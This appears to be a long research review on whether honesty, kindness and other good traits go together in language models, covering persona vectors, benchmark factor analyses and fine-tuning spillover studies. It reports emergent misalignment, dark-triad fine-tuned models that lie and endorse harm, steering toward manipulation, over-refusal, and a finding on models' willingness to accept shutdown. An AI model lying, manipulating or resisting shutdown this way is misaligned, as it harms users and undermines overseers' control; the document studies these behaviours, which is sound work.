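Malicious characters in text also lie and threaten people, so the Assistant becomes more likely to do both, although no training example showed it doing either. If the user had asked for flawed code, all three characters would have supplied it, so the probabilities would barely have changed. Marks and colleagues cite experiments that found both effects.

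The same reasoning applies to less dramatic choices. Developers who want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential can train it to say it doesn't know them or to decline to reveal them. Marks and colleagues expect the first approach to produce a character more willing to lie.

Real training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps and never calculates these probabilities explicitly. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version, in which fine-tuning only updates the odds on different characters, somewhat too strong for the evidence. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that was about to give the result of a coin flip, which would decide between a harmless task and a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote the result that led to the harmless task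 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while the version without post-training was close to even over many such flips. Something like the Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote in the user's message.

Post-training might also create a mechanism for switching between personas. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to adopt whichever persona best holds each user's attention. Each persona could have a coherent character, but the assistant might be warm with one user and cynical with the next.

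### Directions inside a model

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. Just as two numbers specify a point on a map, a list of several thousand numbers specifies a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of changing all the numbers together in fixed proportions.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activations, which they called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a propensity to make things up. The method needs only a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract the second average from the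 first. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations strengthens the trait in the model's responses, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Later researchers used the same method to find ten directions for the Big Five, one for each end of each trait.

Persona vectors make the idea of a shared core fairly concrete. If the directions for honesty and kindness are at right angles, pushing the activations towards honesty doesn't move them towards kindness. If the angle is 60 degrees, each unit of movement towards honesty also moves them half a unit towards kindness, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5.

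Marks and colleagues report that training, instructions and examples in a prompt can all shift a model along the same persona vectors, which suggests that training often moves the model between characters it could already portray. Lu and colleagues found another direction, the "Assistant Axis", which has the Assistant near one end, close to helpful human professionals. This axis already exists after pre-training, so post-training doesn't build the Assistant from nothing. But Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may recognise concepts learned in pre-training more easily than those learned later, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

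The vectors also don't show that a model has learned how real people behave. Chen and colleagues found that the evil vector breaks down into narrower features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Unlike manipulation, conspiracy theories aren't a dark trait, and they may be part of the vector because they often appear in the same kinds of unpleasant writing.

### Personality structure in text

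The Big Five and HEXACO are both based largely on people's ratings of adjectives. Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, tried to recover a similar structure without any raters. They put each of 435 adjectives into a sentence about someone's personality, with two blanks before the adjective, and ran it through the language model DeBERTa, which represented what might fill the blanks as 1,024 numbers. They then correlated these numbers for each pair of adjectives and compared the results with 899 sets of ratings that people had made of themselves or someone they knew.

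The correlation had the same sign in both sources for 75% of the pairs. The first three components resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness, and their similarity to the components in people's ratings was .89, .79 and .79. Only the first is high enough to count as fairly similar by the standard Cutler and Condon adopt. Neuroticism and openness barely appeared.

The first component was about as large as the next two combined, and it looks like general goodness. "Sincere", "generous" and "kind" all load about .80 on it. The loadings on the first five components imply a correlation of about .71 between "sincere" and "kind", while McGrath's data imply a correlation of .48 between honesty and kindness in people. However, "intelligent" also loads .77 on the first component and has an implied correlation of .62 with "sincere". Sincerity and intelligence seem unlikely to be so closely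 related in people, so the component probably contains a good deal of halo effect.

The correlations from text were also much larger than those from ratings, with average absolute values of .248 and .086. Cutler and Condon attribute this to noise in the ratings. If noise were the whole explanation, only about 35% of the variance in a typical rating would be reliable, which seems low even for a rating of a single word. But correlations across a model's internal numbers needn't be on the same scale as correlations across people.

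Other researchers have asked language models how questionnaire items correlate. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) used 249 pairs of items, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". It compared two general language models from 2024 with 254 laypeople, 272 academics in psychology and related fields, and PersonalityMap, a specialised system trained on the correlations of nearly a million other pairs.

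| Predictor | Average error of one person or run | Correlation of group's median predictions with the true values |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | .29 | .88 |
| Academics | .20 | .90 |
| GPT-4o | .14 | .78 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .11 | .80 |
| PersonalityMap (one run) | .07 | .91 |

GPT-4o had a smaller average error than about 70% of the academics, and Claude 3 Opus had a smaller one than about 95%. The models did less well on the measure in the last column. When Schoenegger and colleagues took the median prediction for each pair, even laypeople were better than the models at telling which pairs were more strongly related. The researchers suspect that the models' errors are small because the models are good at judging how large such correlations usually are.

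Memorised results could explain some of this success, since the items came from a published questionnaire. Memorisation is less likely to explain a 2026 study, reported by The Jerusalem Post, in which ChatGPT accurately predicted the correlations in two questionnaires before anyone had answered them. The items in one questionnaire, which was based on astrology, didn't correlate well with each other, so ChatGPT was apparently not just predicting that all items in a questionnaire correlate. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, also found that the wording of items is enough for accurate predictions.

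Knowing how traits go together in people is different from having those traits. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing how a model portrays a character. The researchers gave language models the answers of 816 Chinese adults to 20 Big Five questions and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as each person. The correlations in Gemini 2.5's answers followed the human ones closely but were about 1.42 times as large, so a human correlation of .30 became roughly .43. The correlations were also larger than the human ones for all the other language models.

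Liu and colleagues conclude that the models filter out the noise in people's answers. This can explain only part of why the models' correlations are larger than people's. The average reliability was .87 for the models' answers and .75 for people's, which would make the models' correlations about .87 / .75, or 1.16, times as large. Even noise-free answers would make them only 1 / .75, or 1.33, times as large. The task probably contributed too, because the models had to predict everything else from the same 20 answers alone. A model that predicts anxiety entirely from neuroticism will make the two correlate almost perfectly, even if they are only loosely related in people.

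Personas written by language models don't always show the human pattern of traits. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), the personas' extraversion and neuroticism matched well across two questionnaires. But psychoticism, which should go with low agreeableness, was only weakly related to agreeableness, and sometimes in the wrong direction. This may be because the psychoticism scale has known reliability problems.

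### Conduct, or beliefs about conduct?

Text contains people's beliefs about which traits go together, and these beliefs may be neater than the real pattern. In the 1970s Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade argued that personality ratings have the same problem. They reviewed seven studies in which observers recorded behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. The pattern of correlations in the ratings had a correlation of .75 with the similarity of the words' meanings, but only about .25 with the pattern in the recorded behaviour.

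Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, blame the way the observers recorded behaviour. Observers typically ticked only the category that fitted best, so an act that counted as dominant got a zero for extraverted, although the two overlap. If observers tick each of eight categories once, every pair correlates at -1/7, or -.14, even pairs whose meanings imply a correlation of .71. In their own experiment, observers immediately rated behaviour on every category, and those ratings fully explained the link between word meaning and memory.

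This is a good answer to the claim that memory distorts the pattern, but an immediate rating is still a judgement in words. Berman and Kenny (1976), in *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, found that assumptions about which traits occur together biased both immediate and later ratings, by about the same amount whatever the true correlation was.

A language model learns from text that mixes facts with judgements. In *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) explain that ratings of two traits can correlate because the words overlap in meaning, the traits share a cause, one trait affects the other, the rater's opinion of the person influences both ratings, or the rater has a habit of agreeing. All but the last of these should leave traces in ordinary writing, which doesn't show whether a correlation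 comes from people's conduct or from a writer's dislike of someone.

*Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) explained 60% to 86% of the variance in the response patterns of workplace surveys using only the similarity in meaning between questions. This could mean that survey answers mostly reflect language. But language should also match real differences between people reasonably well if people developed words for traits by observing one another, as Cutler and Condon assume.

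Accounts of what people did may be a better guide to how traits go together than adjectives are. Semin and Greenslade argue in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* that similarity of meaning affects trait words but not words for specific acts. A model that learned mainly from accounts of acts might therefore acquire a looser pattern, closer to the correlation of .23 between Hartshorne and May's honesty tests. For that model, a thousand examples of flawed code would mainly be evidence about how the programmer codes, much as a child's cheating many times on the same puzzle is little evidence about whether the child steals. A model that learned mainly from stories about heroes and villains would predict that the programmer is bad in most other ways too.

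Models' descriptions of themselves seem more coherent than their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that the traits models reported rarely predicted what they did in behavioural tasks, and that the links that did appear often differed from those in people. Giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove that a model has a coherent character either. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people answered duplicate personality items identically about 73% of the time. A model called Scout did so 93% of the time, but contradicted itself on about 21% of items with opposite meanings.

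### Different causes of coherence

Even if text describes people accurately, a model may lack the causes that link a person's traits to each other, such as genes, upbringing and the risk of losing friends by lying. It may also lack emotions such as guilt, which gives people a reason to avoid both lying and cruelty.

A model may not need these causes to reproduce their effects. If people who feel guilty about lying also apologise for being unkind, a model can learn to predict both from text. Marks and colleagues report that Claude models express distress when users repeatedly request harmful content, and they know of no part of the training that would directly encourage this. But a model has nothing like genes or old friendships to keep a learned character stable when training rewards conflict with it.

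Training itself can also make good traits occur together, because one company's staff decide which replies to reward, and their idea of a good assistant probably includes both honesty and kindness. But if the people or programs that grade replies prefer reassurance to bad news, they will make a model seem kinder and less honest.

These views lead to different expectations about a model that developers train only to be more honest:

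| If the model's traits mostly come from | Effect on other traits | Where the effect should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in people's real conduct | Small to moderate gains, largest in traits close to honesty, such as fairness and modesty | In conduct as well as self-descriptions |
| Beliefs about good and bad people | Larger gains in almost everything favourable, perhaps even apparent intelligence | More in self-descriptions than in conduct |
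| Separate training rewards | Little or no gain unless the rewards also favour the other traits | In situations similar to the training examples |

All three explanations could be partly true of the same model. Comparing finished models from different companies is a poor way to tell the explanations apart, because a company that works hard on honesty probably works hard on kindness too. Its models would then score well on both even if neither trait affected the other.

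## Do good traits go together across different language models?

Psychologists test whether good traits go together by measuring many people and correlating their scores. Researchers can do the same with language models by treating each model as one person.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, using 904 scenarios that make it harder to behave well. In one, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user claims that experienced founders have approved the numbers. A model does well if it sticks to its objection. Claude Opus 4.5, itself one of the 24 models, scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 5 the best score for every behaviour.

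About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive. The average correlation was .54, more than twice the average between the Big Five traits in people. At that correlation, if scores follow bell curves, about 68% of models above average on one behaviour are also above average on another. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%, a pattern Petrova and Burden compare to the general factor of intelligence. They also cite a reliability of .978, but this isn't further evidence, because by the Spearman–Brown formula any 37 measures with an average correlation of .54 have a reliability of about .98.

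Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading (-.113). Petrova and Burden take this to mean that generally well-behaved models show less self-preservation. But under their scoring guide, a model scores high for supporting a switch that could shut it down, so the negative loading would mean that well-behaved models were slightly less willing to accept shutdown. Neither conclusion is safe, because with 24 models, a correlation of -.113 has a 95% confidence interval from about -.49 to .30.

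### Eight benchmarks and three factors

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) got a different result using eight existing safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, adjusting for question difficulty, and analysed the 134 models with complete data. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, with an error index of .32 (a close fit requires less than .06). Three factors explained 77%.

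| Factor | Benchmarks | What they mostly test | How the answers were scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Refusing harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful | By language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Avoiding common falsehoods, refusing harmful requests | By a classifier or a text-similarity measure |
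| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests, handling sensitive health questions | By matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard gives models credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench-Hard. Real models show a milder version of this trade-off, with correlations of -.67 to -.77 between OR-Bench-Hard and the two main refusal benchmarks. Refusal strictness was unrelated to truthfulness (.01). The average correlation among all eight benchmarks was only .10.

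The factor names are only approximate. Do-Not-Answer, for example, consists of harmful requests but was grouped with TruthfulQA. The three groups also match the three scoring methods in the last column, so some of the separation may come from the scoring. For example, phrase matching might miss unusually worded refusals in both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which would make their scores rise and fall together. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only the existence of at least two factors robust.

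The choice of measures probably explains much of the disagreement. Under Petrova and Burden's scoring guide, an ideal answer is helpful as well as safe, and they did not measure excessive refusal separately. A model that refuses too readily could therefore lose points on many behaviours at once, which would raise the correlations between them. Some of the behaviours they measured also overlap heavily, such as deception, strategic deception, resistance to deception and lying by omission. The first two correlated at .93. In people, too, a list of traits that all concern harming others looks more unified than one that includes humour and love of learning.

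*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed an even narrower set of measures, refusals on a single benchmark of harmful requests in several languages, and found one dominant factor. This is good evidence that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others, but it doesn't show whether those models are also honest.

TruthfulQA doesn't cleanly measure honesty either, because a model can repeat a popular misconception without knowing better. Petrova and Burden cite research in which TruthfulQA scores rose strongly with general capability. They also cite a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy, on which honesty was unrelated to capability. Models willing to lie may therefore still be more likely than others to help with a crime, despite the near-zero correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness.

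### Twenty-four models from nine developers

Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, so they aren't independent cases. In Petrova and Burden's published scores, differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in models' overall scores. Random groups of the same sizes would account for about 35% on average. All three Claude models scored at least 4.33, and all three Mistral models scored 3.16 or less.

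Models from the same developer are so similar that, under the usual correction for clustered samples, these 24 provide about as much information as ten unrelated models. A single correlation of .54 has a 95% confidence interval from .17 to .77 with 24 independent models, but from about -.14 to .87 with ten. The average over hundreds of pairs is more stable than any single correlation, but all the correlations depend on models from the same few companies.

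The larger sample has the same problem to a lesser degree. Alibaba made 36 of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected, and several models from other companies are modified versions of Meta's Llama. Two catalogue entries appeared to be the same model under different names.

Models from different companies can be surprisingly alike. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with two possible courses of action. Where people were evenly divided, ten models from different families still agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. This agreement leaves less variation between models for testing whether traits go together, and it suggests that models from different companies aren't fully independent.

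### Capability and developers' effort

More capable models behaved better. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of .72 between the general factor and an index of capability, using the 19 models for which they had both. To see how much this could matter, suppose capability is related to each behaviour only through the general factor. Two behaviours that correlate at .54 would each load about .73 on that factor and correlate at about .73 × .72 = .53 with capability. Holding capability constant would reduce the correlation between them to

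(.54 - .53²) / (1 - .53²) = .36.

So capability could explain much of the pattern, but not all of it. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 19 models, and the true correlation with capability could be anywhere from about .40 to .89.

Capability may also help models behave well. One scenario begins with innocent questions about passwords and gradually moves towards breaking into someone else's account. A model that can't see where the questions are heading will fail, even if it would refuse a direct request for the same help. Hartshorne and May found that more intelligent children tended to be more honest, and the reason for this link was just as unclear.

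A company's effort is harder to separate from a shared core, because a company that works hard on one behaviour probably works hard on the others too. If this effort correlates at about .73 with each behaviour, any two behaviours will correlate at about .54 (.73 squared, allowing for rounding). A single disposition inside each model would produce the same correlation.

Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility but also suggest that training one property may improve others. Their data can't support that, because they compare finished models and don't change one behaviour at a time. Companies also seem to have different strengths. OpenAI's models averaged 4.43 for robustness to attacks such as jailbreaks, well above Anthropic's 3.92, although Anthropic's models scored higher overall.

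Someone choosing between finished models can use these correlations without knowing what causes them. The loadings imply a correlation of about .83 between honesty and resistance to manipulation, so about four fifths of models that are above average on one would be above average on the other. A developer who improves only the honesty of one model needs to know the cause before expecting its resistance to manipulation to improve too.

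### Could the judge create the factor?

If a model's general manner makes a good impression on the judge, all of its scores could rise, as with the halo effect in ratings of people. Petrova and Burden used Claude as the judge, and its scores correlated at .84 with the average scores of human raters on 50 conversations. On about 450 conversations, Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than others. Judges from OpenAI and Google rated them 0.39 and 0.35 points higher, so Claude doesn't seem to have favoured its own family.

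These checks don't rule out a halo effect that all the judges share. The human raters and the judge agreed well on scores but poorly on which specific failings a conversation contained (.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). This could be because the descriptions of the failings were ambiguous or because the scores rest largely on an overall impression.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that judges do share one impression. Their ratings of models' wordiness correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for human raters, although they were supposed to rate unnecessary elaboration rather than length. A cleaner test for a halo effect would correlate one judge's honesty scores with another judge's manipulation scores, as psychologists do when they collect ratings from more than one person.

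### When the context rewards looking good or bad

Questionnaires take much less work than hundreds of realistic scenarios, and researchers have given models many of the same questionnaires they give people. But models change their answers according to who seems to be asking. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the dark triad with about 1,000 short situations per trait. Each had four possible responses, two of which expressed the trait. In the baseline condition, the researchers told the models that their answers were private and that no answer was right or wrong.

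Two other contexts rewarded looking good. One was a job application at a psychological treatment centre, and the other was a court review that could lead to easier custody conditions. Two more contexts rewarded looking bad. In one, the job was to lead a reorganisation that would harm employees. In the other, signs of psychological impairment could lead to treatment instead of punishment. None of these prompts told the models how to answer.

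Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when looking good was an advantage, and higher when looking bad was. The changes were generally larger in the job scenarios than in the court scenarios. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, partly because most models started near zero and couldn't go much lower. When Popa and colleagues explicitly asked for a "ruthless strategic profile" in the leadership scenario, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

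Human job applicants also make themselves look better, but calling this "faking" assumes that the respondent is hiding a true level of the trait. A model may instead treat the description of a ruthless job as information about which character to portray. If so, the baseline is just another context, and we have no special reason to think its scores show what the model is really like.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, avoided the problem by giving nine models characters to play. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and asked the models to answer as each persona, either honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, asking for the best impression moved answers strongly in the desirable direction. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between two statements that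 were about equally desirable, and the answers still largely matched the intended profiles. Researchers can therefore use this format to measure a character they have assigned, but the results don't show that a model without an assigned character has a stable profile.

### Do human factors appear in models' answers?

If models had human-like traits, their answers should form roughly the same factors as people's. An early test, *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024), gave 365 people questionnaires on HEXACO and dark traits, and gave the same questionnaires about 400 times to each of three GPT models. The human answers roughly followed the expected six factors, but the models' answers did not. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded statements, which suggests that the wording affected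 the answers more than the trait did.

Honesty-humility correlated between -.33 and -.57 with the dark traits in people, but at about +.41 in GPT-3.5 and between -.22 and -.24 in GPT-4. These models are old, and asking one model the same questions 400 times is more like testing one person 400 times than testing 400 people. Correlations across the repetitions mostly show how the model's random variations go together, and GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to every question about sadism every time.

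Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, compared 50 models on 45 questionnaires. When each questionnaire was reduced to one summary score, a single component explained 47.1% of the variance. The HEXACO summary score correlated with this component at .93, ignoring sign. On their own, these numbers could be read as evidence of a general factor of personality in language models.

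The content of the statements suggests instead that the component partly reflects whether a model describes itself as having human experiences, so Plisiecki and colleagues call it the "Pinocchio dimension". Models high on the component agreed more readily with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less readily with socially desirable ones. A model that denies having feelings may score low on both anxiety and empathy for that reason alone. This interpretation is incomplete, because six ratings of the statements' content explained only 22% of the differences in how strongly statements were related to the component.

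Scores on this component also varied a lot between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro described themselves so differently that their scores were almost two thirds of the full range apart.

Correlations between traits also depend on how the questions are asked. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, reports that factor models of human personality fit language models' questionnaire answers poorly, but that detailed scenarios with a choice of actions produce more sensible correlations, such as a strong negative one between agreeableness and the dark triad. Post-training also makes self-descriptions more coherent. *The Personality Illusion* compared six models before and after instruction training and found that higher self-control went reliably with lower neuroticism, as it does in people, only after the training. If models had simply absorbed the human pattern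 from text, it should have been clearer before that training, although models at that stage are also worse at answering questionnaires.

### Self-descriptions and conduct

Even a coherent self-description may not predict what a model does. In *The Personality Illusion*, only about 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behavioural tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. A few large models did better, with links matching the human direction 82% of the time for the largest Qwen model.

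Human questionnaires may ask language models about the wrong things, so Contreras wrote 300 questions about behaviours typical of these models, such as refusing too much or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five factors that reappeared reliably when the data were split in half. But the models' scores had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings of how the models behaved in ordinary conversations.

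The human ratings were noisy, but not noisy enough to explain why they correlated so weakly with the models' self-reports. They correlated at .51 on average with ratings by language models. People were most consistent when rating how guarded a model was, yet these ratings correlated at -.14 with self-reported guardedness. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, each correlation between self-reports and human ratings is imprecise, but the upper limit of the confidence interval for their average is only .18.

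Models' self-reports of responsiveness, a broad factor that resembles being a good assistant, correlated at .53 with ratings by language-model judges but only .18 with ratings by people. The difference is barely statistically significant and could be due to chance. If it is real, models may share an idea of what a good assistant is like that affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge other models. A researcher who checked self-reports only against language-model judges would wrongly conclude that the questionnaire worked.

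The advice models give also often differs from how they describe themselves. All 25 models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested said they tend not to recommend impulsive action, but most recommended it more than half the time in dilemmas that divided people. The researchers had told the models to pick one option, which may have made them sound more decisive than they usually are. Even so, a model's self-rating often failed to predict whether its advice was more impulsive than other models'.

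Correlations between self-reported traits are therefore weak evidence about whether models that behave well in one way also behave well in others. Suppose models' descriptions of their honesty and kindness each correlate at .09 with their behaviour, the average that Contreras found. Even if the two self-descriptions correlated perfectly, honest and kind behaviour would correlate at only about .01 (.09 × .09) if nothing else connected them.

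## Does changing one trait in a model change the others as human psychology predicts?

Comparing finished models can't show whether training for one trait changes another, so researchers have begun to change one trait at a time and measure the rest. Much of this work was prompted by the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans, which it had never done before the training. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same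 flawed code didn't either when the user had asked for flaws, as the persona selection model would predict.

### Training on dark questionnaires

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, by Roshni Lulla and colleagues, compares people with models. First, 318 adults completed the Short Dark Triad and an empathy questionnaire, and most also took tests that included moral dilemmas and a game in which lying to another player brought a bigger payoff. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on statements from other dark trait questionnaires, each paired with the most extreme dark answer. They used only 36 statements for Machiavellianism and about 140 for all three traits together. None of these statements appear in the Short Dark Triad.

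| | Before training | Trained for Machiavellianism | Trained for narcissism | Trained for psychopathy | Trained for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 | 3.99 |
| Narcissism (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.76 |
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 | 3.57 |
| Endorsed harm that wasn't worth it | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
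| Endorsed harm for a greater good | 50% | 71% | 68% | 71% | 72% |
| Lies for gain (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |

All the dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they were trained for, but the models had also scored highest on it before training. Psychopathy rose the most in every version. Training for narcissism, for example, raised narcissism by 1.04 points and psychopathy by 1.20.

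Dark traits are less closely related in people. If narcissism and psychopathy correlate at .34, as in the worked example at the start, and people vary about equally on both scales, we would expect psychopathy to rise by only about 0.35 points. The models seem to have learned to answer as a generally bad person would, with dark traits that are less distinct from one another than they are in people.

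When a model has been trained on questionnaire answers, a change in its answers to other questionnaire statements is weak evidence that its character has changed. The new statements are similar in content to those used in training, so the model could do well by learning to pick the nastier answer. The dilemmas and the lying game are better evidence, but the models still responded to them with a number on a form, and Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the training limited the models' general usability.

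That damage could explain some of the results. A model that answered at random would tell 1.5 lies out of 3 and endorse half of the harmful actions, and both lying and endorsement of harm that wasn't worth it moved towards those values. But endorsement of harm for a greater good moved away from 50%, so random answers can't explain everything. Models trained on the opposite answers also scored lower than before on all three dark traits, so the content of the training mattered.

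The narcissistic models told the most lies, which matches the human sample, but the evidence in humans is weak. In people whose data was held back for testing, lying and the study's other measures predicted narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average score for everyone.

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) changed Llama 3.3 70B by amplifying three of its internal features instead of training it on questionnaires. These features were more active when the model answered as a manipulative person than as a kind one. Across 12 everyday situations, the darkness of the model's choices rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model became much more willing to take credit for a team's work, but no more willing to let a colleague take the blame for its mistake or to hide a defect from someone buying a car. Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception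 are separable in this model.

Part of the evidence for this is weak. The model's answers in a lying game never changed, even when it was prompted to be deeply Machiavellian, so the game may not measure this model's willingness to lie. The blame and car situations are more convincing because they can detect a more deceptive model. The same prompt raised the average over all 12 situations to 4.83, which is possible only if the answers to those two also rose. However, the amplified model was also more willing to let a misunderstanding continue when it benefited from it, which many people would call deceptive.

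Berg and Lulla also tried amplifying features they had found by searching for labels such as "narcissistic". This raised the model's score on a dark triad questionnaire from 2.56 to 2.96 but did not make its choices any darker.

### Measuring spillover across 24 traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, ran a much broader test. They chose 24 traits, some familiar from psychology, such as honesty-humility, agreeableness and narcissism, and others specific to AI, such as claiming to be sentient. They tried to increase each trait in four ways:

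- a prompt that told the model to show the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, in which the model got a higher reward for answers that showed more of the trait.

They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (which has had no post-training), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They did not use every method on every model. Another model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 on each of the 24 traits.

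Spillover is the change in one trait after training or prompting for another. A model that already scores 95 for kindness has little room to rise, so the researchers stretched the ends of the scale by converting each score *s* to

*L* = ln((*s* + 0.5) / (100.5 - *s*)).

To calculate the spillover for a trait, they averaged *L* over all its test questions before and after the change, subtracted the first average from the second, and divided by the standard deviation of *L* for that trait. A rise from 50 to 57 adds 0.28 to *L*, while a rise from 90 to 97 adds 1.17. If the standard deviation is 2, the spillovers are 0.14 and 0.59.

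To judge each forecasting method, they ranked all the pairs of traits by forecast spillover and again by measured spillover, then correlated the two rankings. This rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores the size of the spillover, so forecasts that are all double the measured values can still get a perfect score. The table gives ρ for several ways of forecasting the effects of fine-tuning. The last column estimates how often an above-average forecast goes with above-average spillover, assuming both follow bell curves; guessing would give 50%.

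| Forecast based on | ρ | Above-average forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other models | .71 | 76% |
| Prompting the same model to show the trait | .58 | 70% |
| Drift (average effect of training for other traits) | .58 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgement, with no theory to follow | .35 | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | .34 | 62% |
| Human trait correlations | .32 | 61% |
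| The models' forecasts about themselves | .24 | 58% |

Human correlations predicted the models' results only slightly better than guessing (ρ = .32). Hunter and colleagues say these correlations capture roughly half of the predictable signal, because the three models' results correlated at only about .69 with one another. That estimate seems generous, because by the reasoning used earlier for questionnaire reliability, a correlation of .69 means the models share about 69% of the variance, while a ρ of .32 accounts for only about 10%.

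The forecasts also relied on Claude Opus 5.5's judgement, not just on human data. Claude received a list of human correlations, estimated how each trait related to six broad factors, and derived the forecasts from those estimates. A trait such as claiming superintelligence has no exact human counterpart, so some of the estimates were guesswork. For the pairs with the strongest human correlations, ρ rose to .41. But Claude's forecasts were about as accurate without the list, so the human correlations didn't noticeably improve on its general judgement.

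Drift predicted spillover much better, which means much of the change didn't depend on the trait the researchers were training. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average and lowered caring about the user by 0.99. Across the 24 traits, these average changes correlated at .88 with the difference between the model and its base version. Fine-tuning for almost anything seems to undo some of the post-training that made the model a good assistant. Even fine-tuning on neutral examples raised compliance and lowered caring, though by much less (0.15 and 0.34).

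If a developer fine-tunes a model for honesty and it then cares less about users, the change may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from a conflict between honesty and caring. Training a second copy on neutral examples, or for several unrelated traits, would show how much of the change is unrelated to honesty.

### Where the human pattern held and where it failed

A ρ of .32 averages over forecasts that were very accurate and forecasts that had the wrong sign. These are some of the results for fine-tuning:

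| Trained for | Effect on | Forecast from people | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | Narcissism | -0.60 | -0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty-humility | -0.60 | -0.08 |
| Power-seeking | Honesty-humility | -0.74 | -0.04 |
| Narcissism | Spitefulness | +0.3 to +0.6 | -0.05 |
| Cooperation | Agreeableness | a rise | -0.52 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | a fall | +0.84 |

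The first row supports the hope that honesty training will improve a model's character more widely. It rests on only two of the three models, because fine-tuning failed to make Qwen3.5-9B noticeably more honest and humble. Fine-tuning for agreeableness, or for caring about the user, worked only in the base version, probably because post-training had already raised these traits close to their limit in the finished one. So the results provide little evidence about what happens when developers use this method to make a finished assistant kinder.

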